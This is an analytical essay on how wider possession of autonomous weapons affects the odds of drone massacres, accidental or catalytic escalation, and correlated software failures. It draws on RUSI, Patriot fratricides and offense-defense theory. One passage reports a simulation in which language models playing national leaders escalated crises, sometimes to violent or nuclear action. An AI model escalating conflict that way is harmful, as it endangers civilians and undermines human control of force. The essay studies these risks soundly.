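Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, expected armed groups to launch bigger drone attacks with more autonomy, but doubted these attacks would ever reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that the film *Slaughterbots* relied on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, that no effective defences would exist, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks.

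Two of these assumptions now look less doubtful. Governments do mass-produce small lethal drones, although they build them for the battlefield, and Iran has armed the Houthis for years. The assumption about large coordinated attacks has held up worst. A small drone carries a small charge, so killing thousands of people takes thousands of working drones, and somebody has to buy, store, move and launch them. In *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, O'Neill (2024) and two colleagues at RUSI, a London defence think tank, judge that armed groups could hardly assemble very large numbers without "creating a significant footprint", which would give police and intelligence agencies a chance to intervene. The claim that drones are hard to detect is therefore truer of one shipment than of the months of preparation for a huge attack.

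Getting the drones to cooperate as a swarm is another obstacle, and Kallenborn expected armed groups to find it especially difficult. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* reports that Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat in May 2021, and that swarms need a strong industrial base.

No terrorist has yet committed the kind of massacre that the film depicts. A critic of the Institute emphasized this three years after the film came out, in a reply to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. Some of the experts in The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* were baffled that terrorists had not carried out the kind of armed drone attack the experts feared. Nine years without such an attack are good evidence that it was not cheap and easy in 2017. They are weaker evidence about the next nine years, because the first credible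 reports of drones selecting human victims in Ukraine appeared only in 2026.

The July 2026 essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that most of the technology needed for drone weapons of mass destruction now exists. Commenters disagreed about who would want such weapons. One argued that Islamic State-style terrorists prefer trucks and knives because such attacks are simple. Another thought Hezbollah was more likely to use them, because it faces a guarded border that trucks cannot easily cross and already receives drones from Iran. The second view fits the record better, because the armed groups that have done most with drones have generally had a state supplier, territory or both.

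### What the number of holders does to the odds

Let p be the chance that a holder commits a mass killing in a given year, and assume for now that every holder has the same p and decides independently. Each holder refrains with probability 1 − p, so all n of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a 0.1% chance of committing a deliberate mass killing in a given year, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. The risk also builds up over time, so ten holders over ten years carry the same risk as a hundred over one year.

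Nobody knows the value of p, but nuclear weapons provide a rough check. About nine states have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years since Nagasaki without using them in war. If each state had a 1% chance of using them every year, the chance of such a record would be less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). At 0.1% a year, it would be about 61%. The record is therefore evidence against a p of 1%, but it cannot distinguish 0.1% from zero. It also comes from governments that feared nuclear retaliation, and that fear would restrain a small armed group much less.

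Some holders are much more likely to attack than others, so the total risk can depend far more on who holds the weapons than on how many do. If 99 holders each have a 0.01% chance of attacking and one has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one attack is 5.9%. Disarming the most dangerous holder would cut that to about 1%, while disarming fifty of the others would cut it only to about 5.5%.

Later holders may also be more dangerous than early ones, because suppliers become less careful or because the software can be copied without a supplier. If the first ten holders have a p of 0.1% and the next ninety have 0.5%, the yearly chance of a mass killing is 37%, compared with 9.5% if all hundred had a p of 0.1%. Early holders could instead be the more dangerous ones if the most aggressive parties get the weapons first. Either way, people who want to commit a massacre have more reason than others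 to seek the weapons, so holders are not a random sample of humanity.

Holders also respond to the same events. Suppose none of a hundred holders would attack in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a regional war or a wave of extremism raises each one's chance to 1%. The average chance per holder is still 0.1% a year. Averaged over the ten years, the annual chance of at least one attack falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The simple formula can therefore overstate the chance of any attack in a given year and understate the chance of several. One successful attack might also inspire others.

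### Smaller arsenals, more attacks

The formula counts all attacks equally, whatever their size. The table shows what happens if no more than 10,000 drones exist, each holder has an equal share and a 0.1% chance of attacking each year, and an attacker uses all its drones.

| Holders | Drones each | Yearly chance of at least one attack | Largest attack by one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 drones |
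| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 drones |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% | 100 drones |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% | 10 drones |

In every row, attackers use ten drones a year on average. With one holder, an attack with all 10,000 happens about once in a thousand years, while with a thousand holders, attacks with ten drones happen in most years. Splitting the arsenal makes massacres more frequent but the worst one smaller, so it lowers catastrophic risk if only the largest attacks count as catastrophic. It may also reduce total deaths if police or local defences can stop small attacks but not huge ones.

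These benefits depend on the holders staying separate. Several could attack together, or one could capture the others' stocks. A holder with ten drones might also be more willing to use them than one with 10,000, because using them seems less serious or because it has less to lose. In that case, splitting the weapons among more holders would increase the average harm as well as the number of attacks.

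When new holders add arsenals instead of dividing an existing one, smaller attacks don't offset the higher chance of an attack. A hundred holders with 10,000 drones each would have the same 9.5% yearly chance of an attack as a hundred with 100 each, but any attack could be a hundred times larger. Weapons mostly spread this way, so this is the more realistic danger where new holders can afford large forces, though many cannot.

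### Which holders could do how much harm

RUSI's study classifies autonomous weapons by sophistication as "minimum viable product", "military off the shelf" or "boutique", which correspond roughly to homemade, ready-made and elite systems.

| Type | Likely holders | How likely to spread | Harm that RUSI expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade | Individuals, criminals, armed groups, weak armies | Very likely | Usually limited, but isolated atrocities are possible |
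| Off-the-shelf | States and larger armed groups with money or a sponsor | Likely | Greater, especially in large numbers |
| Elite | A few of the richest states | Unlikely for now | Greatest, because they could threaten nuclear forces |

In this scheme, the weapons that the most people can get do the least damage. O'Neill considers it impossible to regulate homemade systems by controlling access, because the knowledge and parts are too widespread. The study compares the worst uses of these systems to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, and to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The assassin used a pistol, and the killing led to a world war, so even a small arsenal can sometimes cause great harm.

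RUSI assessed dangers to Western armed forces, however, and its ranking would be different for civilians. Elite systems cost billions because they have to get past air defences or track submarines. A town has no such protection, so a government or militia bent on massacre would have little need for them. The middle group is probably the most dangerous for mass killing, because it could include many holders with large numbers of weapons. Its size depends largely on a few exporters. RUSI regards Iran as arguably the greatest risk and also examines China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

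Two attacks on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq illustrate how much a sponsor can help attackers. In 2006, al-Qaeda sent men with car bombs, and guards killed them before they could damage the plant. In 2019, 25 drones and missiles damaged Abqaiq and a second site. Iranian forces reportedly helped with that attack and may have launched it themselves.

Counting holders is also harder than the table suggests. Islamic State once claimed 31,500 fighters, but O'Neill describes it as many smaller organisations that often pursued their own aims. If each could launch its own drones, a list that counted Islamic State as one holder would miss dozens.

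Parts of the study are out of date. It said in 2024 that small states and armed groups could probably not gather enough data to train reliable targeting software, except for narrow tasks. Cheap computers and leaked or copied models have since lowered that barrier. The difficulty of assembling a large force has changed less, and it still separates the homemade category from the other two.

### Attackers who mean well

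Even holders who want to prevent suffering can make a disaster more likely as their number grows. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everybody cares about the common good and any member can take a step that affects all. Each member judges the step separately, with some error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it is good. One of their examples is the landowner Thomas Austin. Many other people could have released rabbits in Australia and had not, but Austin did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

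The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake. In one of their examples, a typical error is as large as the true harm, which gives each person about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Suppose ten governments have autonomous drones that could carry out a massive strike on a militia that seems to be preparing a genocide, and the strike would in fact kill more civilians than it saved. Nine hold back, but the tenth attacks because it has the most alarming intelligence or the lowest estimate of civilian deaths. If the strike had required sending soldiers into the country, fear of losing them might have held the tenth back too.

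Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anybody in this position should demand more convincing reasons as the group grows, or accept a majority vote. They acknowledge that many mavericks in history were right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed leaking them. But the harm from a mistaken leak is less permanent than the harm from a massacre.

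The model also leaves out the institutions that restrain people who act alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the argument but argues that negotiation, regulation and competition usually keep the curse's effects manageable. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. Autonomous weapons fit all three fairly well, particularly while no treaty governs them. The governments in the example would still have allies, parliaments and generals who could object, so a figure as high as 82% is unlikely, though a militia leader would face fewer objections.

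### When the threat of retaliation works

So far p has been fixed, but a holder's willingness to attack depends partly on whether it expects punishment, and retaliation requires the victim to know who was responsible. Lieber and Press examined a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators identified the culprits in 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. For high-casualty attacks worldwide, the figure was 73%, according to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of their work. They concluded that a state would be as reluctant to give terrorists a nuclear weapon as to launch one itself.

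*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supported better ways to trace nuclear material but warned that the prospects for deterring anonymous attacks were uncertain.

Lieber and Press's argument is also weaker for drones. It relies on a short list of suspects, since few countries sponsor terrorism and, in their judgement, only Pakistan among them had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Far more states and groups can supply drones, often using parts that anyone can buy. Each new holder lengthens the list of suspects, so spreading possession may raise p as well as n. If growth from ten holders to a hundred doubled each holder's yearly chance of attacking from 0.1% to 0.2%, the yearly chance of at least one attack would rise from 1% to 18%, almost twice the 9.5% that the simple formula gives.

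Large drone attacks are hard to hide. Kallenborn argues that a swarm's lack of stealth would keep its user from plausibly denying responsibility, especially if a drone came down intact. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage partly supports him, but investigators there already knew which country was attacking. After the strike on Abqaiq in 2019, the Houthis claimed responsibility while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and neither country openly retaliated against Iran. Uncertainty about who was responsible may have been only one reason, since nobody had died and both governments wanted to avoid a war. Still, a sponsor can benefit when another group accepts the blame.

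Many terrorists want people to know what they did. Min's *Taking Responsibility* found that extremists were more likely to claim attacks that caused many casualties, used suicide bombers or took place in democracies. Groups with specific aims, such as separatists, also claimed attacks more often than groups with sweeping ones. Investigators may therefore quickly learn who was behind a massacre that the threat of retaliation failed to deter. That threat is serious for a movement that governs territory, as the Houthis do, but it would do little to deter an apocalyptic cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

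Governments that kill their own people are even harder to deter, because other states seldom go to war to stop them, even when everyone knows who is responsible. Identifying the attacker therefore deters attacks on powerful foreign countries much better than it deters attacks on a minority at home. Each sale of autonomous weapons to another repressive government adds a holder whom the threat of retaliation barely restrains.

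## How more holders raise the chance of accidents and unintended war

A government that would never choose to commit a massacre can still start a war by mistake. Suppose two cautious rivals face each other across a border with automated air defences and swarms of drones. An accident could unfold as follows:

1. A sensor on one side picks up something ambiguous, such as a civilian aircraft or interference from a friendly radar.
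2. The software classifies it as an incoming attack.
3. A weapon fires, either automatically or because an operator with seconds to decide trusts the screen.
4. The other side's sensors detect a real attack, and its machines fire back at the launcher.
5. The first side's machines now detect a real attack too, and they strike a wider set of targets, such as radars and drone bases.
6. Commanders on both sides find out that they have lost people and equipment, but not who began it.

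Only the first two or three steps involve an error. From the fourth step on, every machine may be working as designed, so better sensors would make such a chain rarer but would not stop it once it had begun. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for instance because of a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing an adversary's red line. The mistaken first shot would be accidental, while a reply that hit a radar the enemy also used to watch for nuclear missiles could be inadvertent.

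*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which armies program their red lines into fleets of many millions of drones. Each automated response crosses another red line, until the war kills almost everyone. This could happen only if governments gave machines control of far more than local defence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a more plausible scenario that combines automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

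### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

The early steps of this chain occurred twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where mistakes are easier to make. In 1992, Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against relying on automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

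On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Register (2004) reported that British investigators linked the error to a failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody could check again before firing. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The safeguard required a human order but did not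 ensure that the officer giving it knew what it would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error per million observations, two million observations would produce two errors on average. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements were against friendly aircraft. A system can therefore identify almost everything it observes correctly and still be wrong nearly a fifth of the times it fires.

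Patriot also intercepted at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles, so turning it off would have removed an effective defense. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

None of these mistakes led to a wider fight, and neither did a third incident, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Toropin (2026) recalls in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the Iran war. Kuwait and the United States did not start fighting each other. Allies have good reason to believe that such a shot was a mistake, but a rival would have reason to suspect an attack and may have weapons ready to answer it.

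### Why a flash war would differ from a flash crash

No known military accident has run through all six steps at machine speed, so the usual example is the 2010 "Flash Crash" in financial markets. On 6 May that year, a fund's program began selling a very large number of futures contracts at a rate tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices collapsed within minutes, although the programs were largely following their instructions.

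A five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall in that market, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. War has no equivalent to either measure. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout when machines are fighting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a market crash affects only money.

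In other respects, the comparison overstates how easily a flash war could start. An order to sell takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, whereas most attack drones can strike only once, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. That may give a commander time to call the drones back, if the radio link works. Machine-speed escalation is most likely where weapons are already within seconds of one another, as with warships in a narrow strait or missile defences along a tense border.

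Armies could also program their weapons to pause, but each then risks being slower than a rival that does not. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. With more rivals, there is a greater chance that one will remove the delay for human decisions and put pressure on the rest to do the same.

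In a 2020 war game by RAND, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. If real commanders did the same, they would switch more weapons to automatic mode just when a false alarm was most dangerous. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often.

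Leaving the decision to people may not help much if they take advice from software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

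### Only rivals in contact count

Each new holder can make its own mistakes, and its machines can also clash with those of every existing holder. The number of pairs that could clash therefore grows faster than the number of holders. With n holders there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 5 holders form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. If every pair independently had a 0.1% chance per year of a serious accidental clash, the yearly chance of at least one would rise from about 1% with 5 holders to about 17% with 20.

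But most pairs are harmless. Norway's drones are very unlikely to meet Brazil's, and if they did, neither government would expect an attack. If each of the 20 holders had only two rivals within reach, there would be 20 dangerous pairs, and the yearly chance of a clash would be about 2%. The risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of holders when weapons spread to countries far apart, and much faster when they spread among nearby enemies.

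This is a problem for proposals to arm groups inside a country as a check on its government. Ten militias in one city form 45 pairs, and every pair is in contact daily. Longer-range weapons and foreign bases also bring distant rivals into contact.

Testing can't remove the danger, because an army can test its systems against one another but not against a rival's secret software. Each time a holder updates its software, it may change how its weapons interact with every rival's.

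### Does removing soldiers make war easier to start?

The pair count takes the chance of a clash as given, but autonomous weapons could also make governments more willing to put their forces in danger. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, share Craycraft's worry that governments will go to war more readily when few of their own people would die. A strong country could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. The weaker side, with few enemy soldiers to attack, might turn to terrorism against civilians. Evenly matched countries might start small conflicts more readily, and some of those would grow.

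Simmons-Edler and colleagues generously assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, fewer deaths per war would not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If automation halved the deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

Evidence that the public finds drone wars easier to accept is mixed. Earlier surveys found more support for drone strikes than for sending troops. In three experiments, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told people that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used, so that they would not infer anything about the mission from the choice. The difference in support disappeared. But leaders may have other reasons to fight. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a game-theoretic model in which two major powers confront each other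 over a third country, and suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by improving the chance of success and lowering the economic cost.

Losing a machine, on the other hand, seems to provoke less retaliation than losing a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to respond to a fictional country that had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told it was a drone, and three were told it was a plane whose crew of four had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the others did. If the three recommendations to strike had been distributed among the seven teams at random, the chance of this pattern would have been one in 35. A separate survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

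Two real incidents also fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Drones may therefore make incidents more common but each one less dangerous. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg's later book reaches much the same conclusion. The total risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose ten incidents a decade each have a 4% chance of becoming a war. If drones raised the number of incidents to 30 and cut the chance to 2%, the expected number of wars per decade would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If they raised the number of incidents only to 15, with the same 2% chance, the expected number would fall to 0.3.

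In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, the lost drone was unarmed and remotely piloted. An autonomous drone that killed a ship's crew by mistake would provoke the anger that was missing from those games, and the victims' government might suspect that someone had ordered the attack.

### How a third party could draw in nuclear powers

Most clashes between drones would fall well short of a catastrophe unless they drew in larger forces. In catalytic escalation, a third party's actions pull nuclear powers into a war with each other. The third party might attack one of them and leave evidence pointing to the other, or provoke one in the hope that the other will come to the third party's defence. In a related plan, South Africa's apartheid government built six nuclear bombs and intended to reveal them in a crisis so that the United States would step in.

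A third party can also do this by accident. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early news reports blamed Russia, which raised the possibility of a war between Russia and NATO. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. An automated system that responded to missiles from the east by launching its own would have fired before anyone could investigate.

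For any two nuclear rivals among 20 holders, 18 others could play this part. Few would want to, and nuclear governments have so far been careful about ambiguous incidents. For example, Russia has repeatedly flown drones into NATO countries, which have tried to shoot them down without escalating further.

Autonomous weapons could also make a nuclear power fear losing its arsenal. A country can wait to see whether an alarm is false if it is sure that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues warn that AI might help an enemy find mobile missile launchers, and that uncrewed vessels might follow or attack submarines. A government afraid of losing its missiles might launch them sooner or automate part of the decision to launch. A country that fell behind in automating its conventional forces might rely more on its nuclear weapons.

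In the last section's ranking, only a few rich states could threaten nuclear forces, but Ukraine has shown that cheap drones can reach some of those forces. In June 2025 it smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases, destroying several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its missiles and submarines were untouched, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise holds that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on whether each side could strike back.

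Leaders may also want automation because it can strengthen a threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader who wanted that advantage would have to accept the risk of a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five, so he told his superiors it was a malfunction.

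Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, three researchers on catastrophic risk, judge these nuclear routes to be much more dangerous than drone swarms themselves. They doubt that swarms will soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions, because existing weapons of mass destruction are a cheaper way to kill on that scale. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger from AI is exaggerated. Horowitz and colleagues know of many accidents that raised tensions but no war that began by accident, though in the decades that record covers, a person nearly always had time to check.

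### Do more armed rivals bring caution or accidents?

Political scientists have argued about a similar question for nuclear weapons since 1981, when Kenneth Waltz proposed that their gradual spread might make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that even a reckless leader can see that a nuclear war would destroy his country. He also argued that a small arsenal can deter an enemy as long as some of it would survive an attack, so new nuclear states don't need large forces or hair-trigger alert.

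Scott Sagan replied that organisations control weapons, and they don't behave like one sensible leader. Officers may favour attacking before a rival is ready, follow routines that don't fit the situation and hide their mistakes. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody foresaw. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American radar operators mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida, because someone was running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

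Both sides of the Sagan-Waltz debate can find support in the 1999 Kargil War, which India and Pakistan fought a year after each had tested nuclear weapons. The war happened despite the bombs, which fits Sagan's view, but both governments kept it limited, which fits Waltz's.

Waltz's argument transfers poorly to autonomous weapons. He relied on the certainty that using nuclear weapons would be ruinous, but Russia and Ukraine launch hundreds of thousands of drones a month and both governments are still in power. Other holders can see from this that they can survive using drones and being attacked by them. Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly and to states, which have cities to lose. His premise that a victim could retaliate does hold up fairly well, because small drones are easy to scatter and hide, so enough would usually survive an attack. If drone forces became able to destroy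 whole cities, their holders might become as cautious as nuclear powers, but they would probably have made many smaller mistakes first.

Sagan's premises fit swarms better, because swarms are complicated, they leave little time to correct an error, and some of their holders will be badly trained or at war. However, a nuclear accident could kill millions, while most drone accidents would kill few people or none. Armies also use drones often, so they get many chances to learn from small failures, which those in charge of nuclear weapons rarely get.

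The Patriot case suggests that armies learn poorly from failures. The identification equipment that performed so badly in Iraq had already failed in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. More holders will therefore probably mean more accidents, most of them small. The number that become catastrophes depends mainly on how closely those holders are tied to nuclear powers and other very large forces.

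### When one fault reaches every weapon

Concentrating autonomous weapons under one command would remove clashes between holders, but a bad software update, a successful hack or a mistaken order could then affect the entire force at once. With separate systems, one can fail without the others, and those still working might contain the damage. If several people had to consent to an order, they could catch a mistaken one, but they might never see a fault that makes weapons fire without an order.

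Suppose a control system has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every weapon it controls attack the wrong targets. The table compares one system that controls 10,000 drones with ten that control 1,000 each.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of any such fault | Yearly chance that all 10,000 drones are affected |
|---|---|---|
| One central system | 1% | 1% |
| Ten systems with nothing in common | 9.6% | Practically zero (0.01¹⁰) |
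| Ten systems, with a tenth of each one's risk shared by all | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Ten identical systems that always fail together | 1% | 1% |

In each of the first four rows, faults affect the same average number of drones per year. As with splitting an arsenal, separation makes small failures more common and total failure much rarer. But even a small amount of shared risk removes most of the protection. When a tenth of the risk is shared by all ten systems, total failure is still a tenth as likely as under central command.

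Separate holders that share software fail together only if they have the same flaw and something triggers it in all of them before anyone can correct it. The trigger could be an update that a supplier sends to every customer, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It could also be an unusual pattern of radar signals, or an image that an enemy has found will fool the targeting software. Two armies that use the same program in different climates, with different settings and update schedules, are less likely to encounter the trigger at the same time.

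Buying from different suppliers reduces the risk of shared failures less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and ran each version through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Targeting models trained on the same battlefield videos could likewise have similar weaknesses.

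This problem gets worse as autonomous weapons spread because many new holders will copy software or buy it from the same few exporters. A world with 50 holders might have only five independent systems, so it would have the extra rivalries of 50 holders but much less of the protection that separate systems can give.

A single holder can get some of that protection without creating rivals by running different software in different units and delaying updates in some of them. Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, describes a RAND report that recommends the US military use AI in ways that draw on cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates with that freedom could keep fighting if they lost contact with headquarters, and might notice that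 an order made no sense. They could also make more mistakes of their own, and a government that feared a coup might not want to give them that freedom.

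## Whether defense keeps up as weapons spread

A massacre or an accidental attack does far less harm if defenses can stop most of the weapons. The danger each new holder adds therefore depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how costly or difficult a successful attack is compared with defending against it. Ten armed neighbours can all be fairly safe at once if the balance favours defense, but otherwise each has to fear the other nine.

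### How arming for safety alarms the neighbours

States that all want peace may still arm against one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that a state that arms to protect itself often makes others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, which gave them a reason to build navies of their own.

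How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Together these give four cases:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states have reason to strike early | States still alarm one another, but all can be reasonably safe |
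| They look different | Aggression is possible, but a state that buys offensive weapons gives a warning | Safest, because states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

Jervis used two questions to judge whether attack or defense has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. When defense costs more than attack, the main effect is arms races, while an advantage to striking first makes a crisis more likely to become a war.

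Leaders can also misjudge the balance between offense and defense. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they hurried to mobilise when the crisis came. But trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if leaders had known this, each side would have rushed for its own trenches rather than the enemy's territory.

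He thought that in most periods defense had the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons were hard to tell apart. Short-range drones in Ukraine fit that description fairly well, since the same quadcopter can stop an assault or support one.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, respond to critics who complain that scholars have no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenders, the balance is 3 to 1. The definition is clear enough, but before a war the attacker's cost is an estimate, and it depends on much more than weapons.

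Skill and terrain can change whether attack or defense succeeds. In 1940, German tanks broke through the Ardennes forest and France fell within weeks. Jervis quotes a historian's judgement that French tanks could have cut off the attack and turned it into a disaster for Germany if they had been properly concentrated in reserve. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors combine into a meaningful offense-defense balance.

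Early judgements about new weapons have also been unreliable. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts thought cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, because a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Jervis could not reach a firm judgement even after closer study of the war. People could draw the same hasty conclusion from the $400 drone that destroyed a $19 million helicopter in 2026.

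The same weapon can also serve both purposes. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its advancing troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis still thought some distinctions were possible. A fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. By these tests, an automated gun fixed to the roof of a power station is defensive, and a truck with a hundred hidden drones is offensive. Most drones fall in between.

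Theorists disagree about whether a stronger defense always helps. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, but worst when offense has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. In the moderate case, they must arm heavily to deter attack, and any wars they fight are large. When offense has a large advantage, wars are more likely but smaller and quicker, though a quick war can still include a massacre of civilians.

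### What happens when both sides buy more

The balance between offense and defense can shift even if the weapons stay the same. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In its model of an invasion, the defender must guard a border without knowing where the attack will come.

Suppose the border has ten places to attack, and no more than 1,000 soldiers can fight usefully at any one of them. The attacker loses two soldiers for each defending soldier it defeats. The defender spreads its troops evenly across the ten places, while the attacker concentrates its troops at as few as possible.

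| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

At first, larger armies help the attacker, who can send more soldiers through thinly held points. As the armies keep growing, the attacker runs out of room to outnumber the defenders at any one point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage defensive saturation. They found the same pattern in the search for unknown software flaws, where attackers gain first and defenders later.

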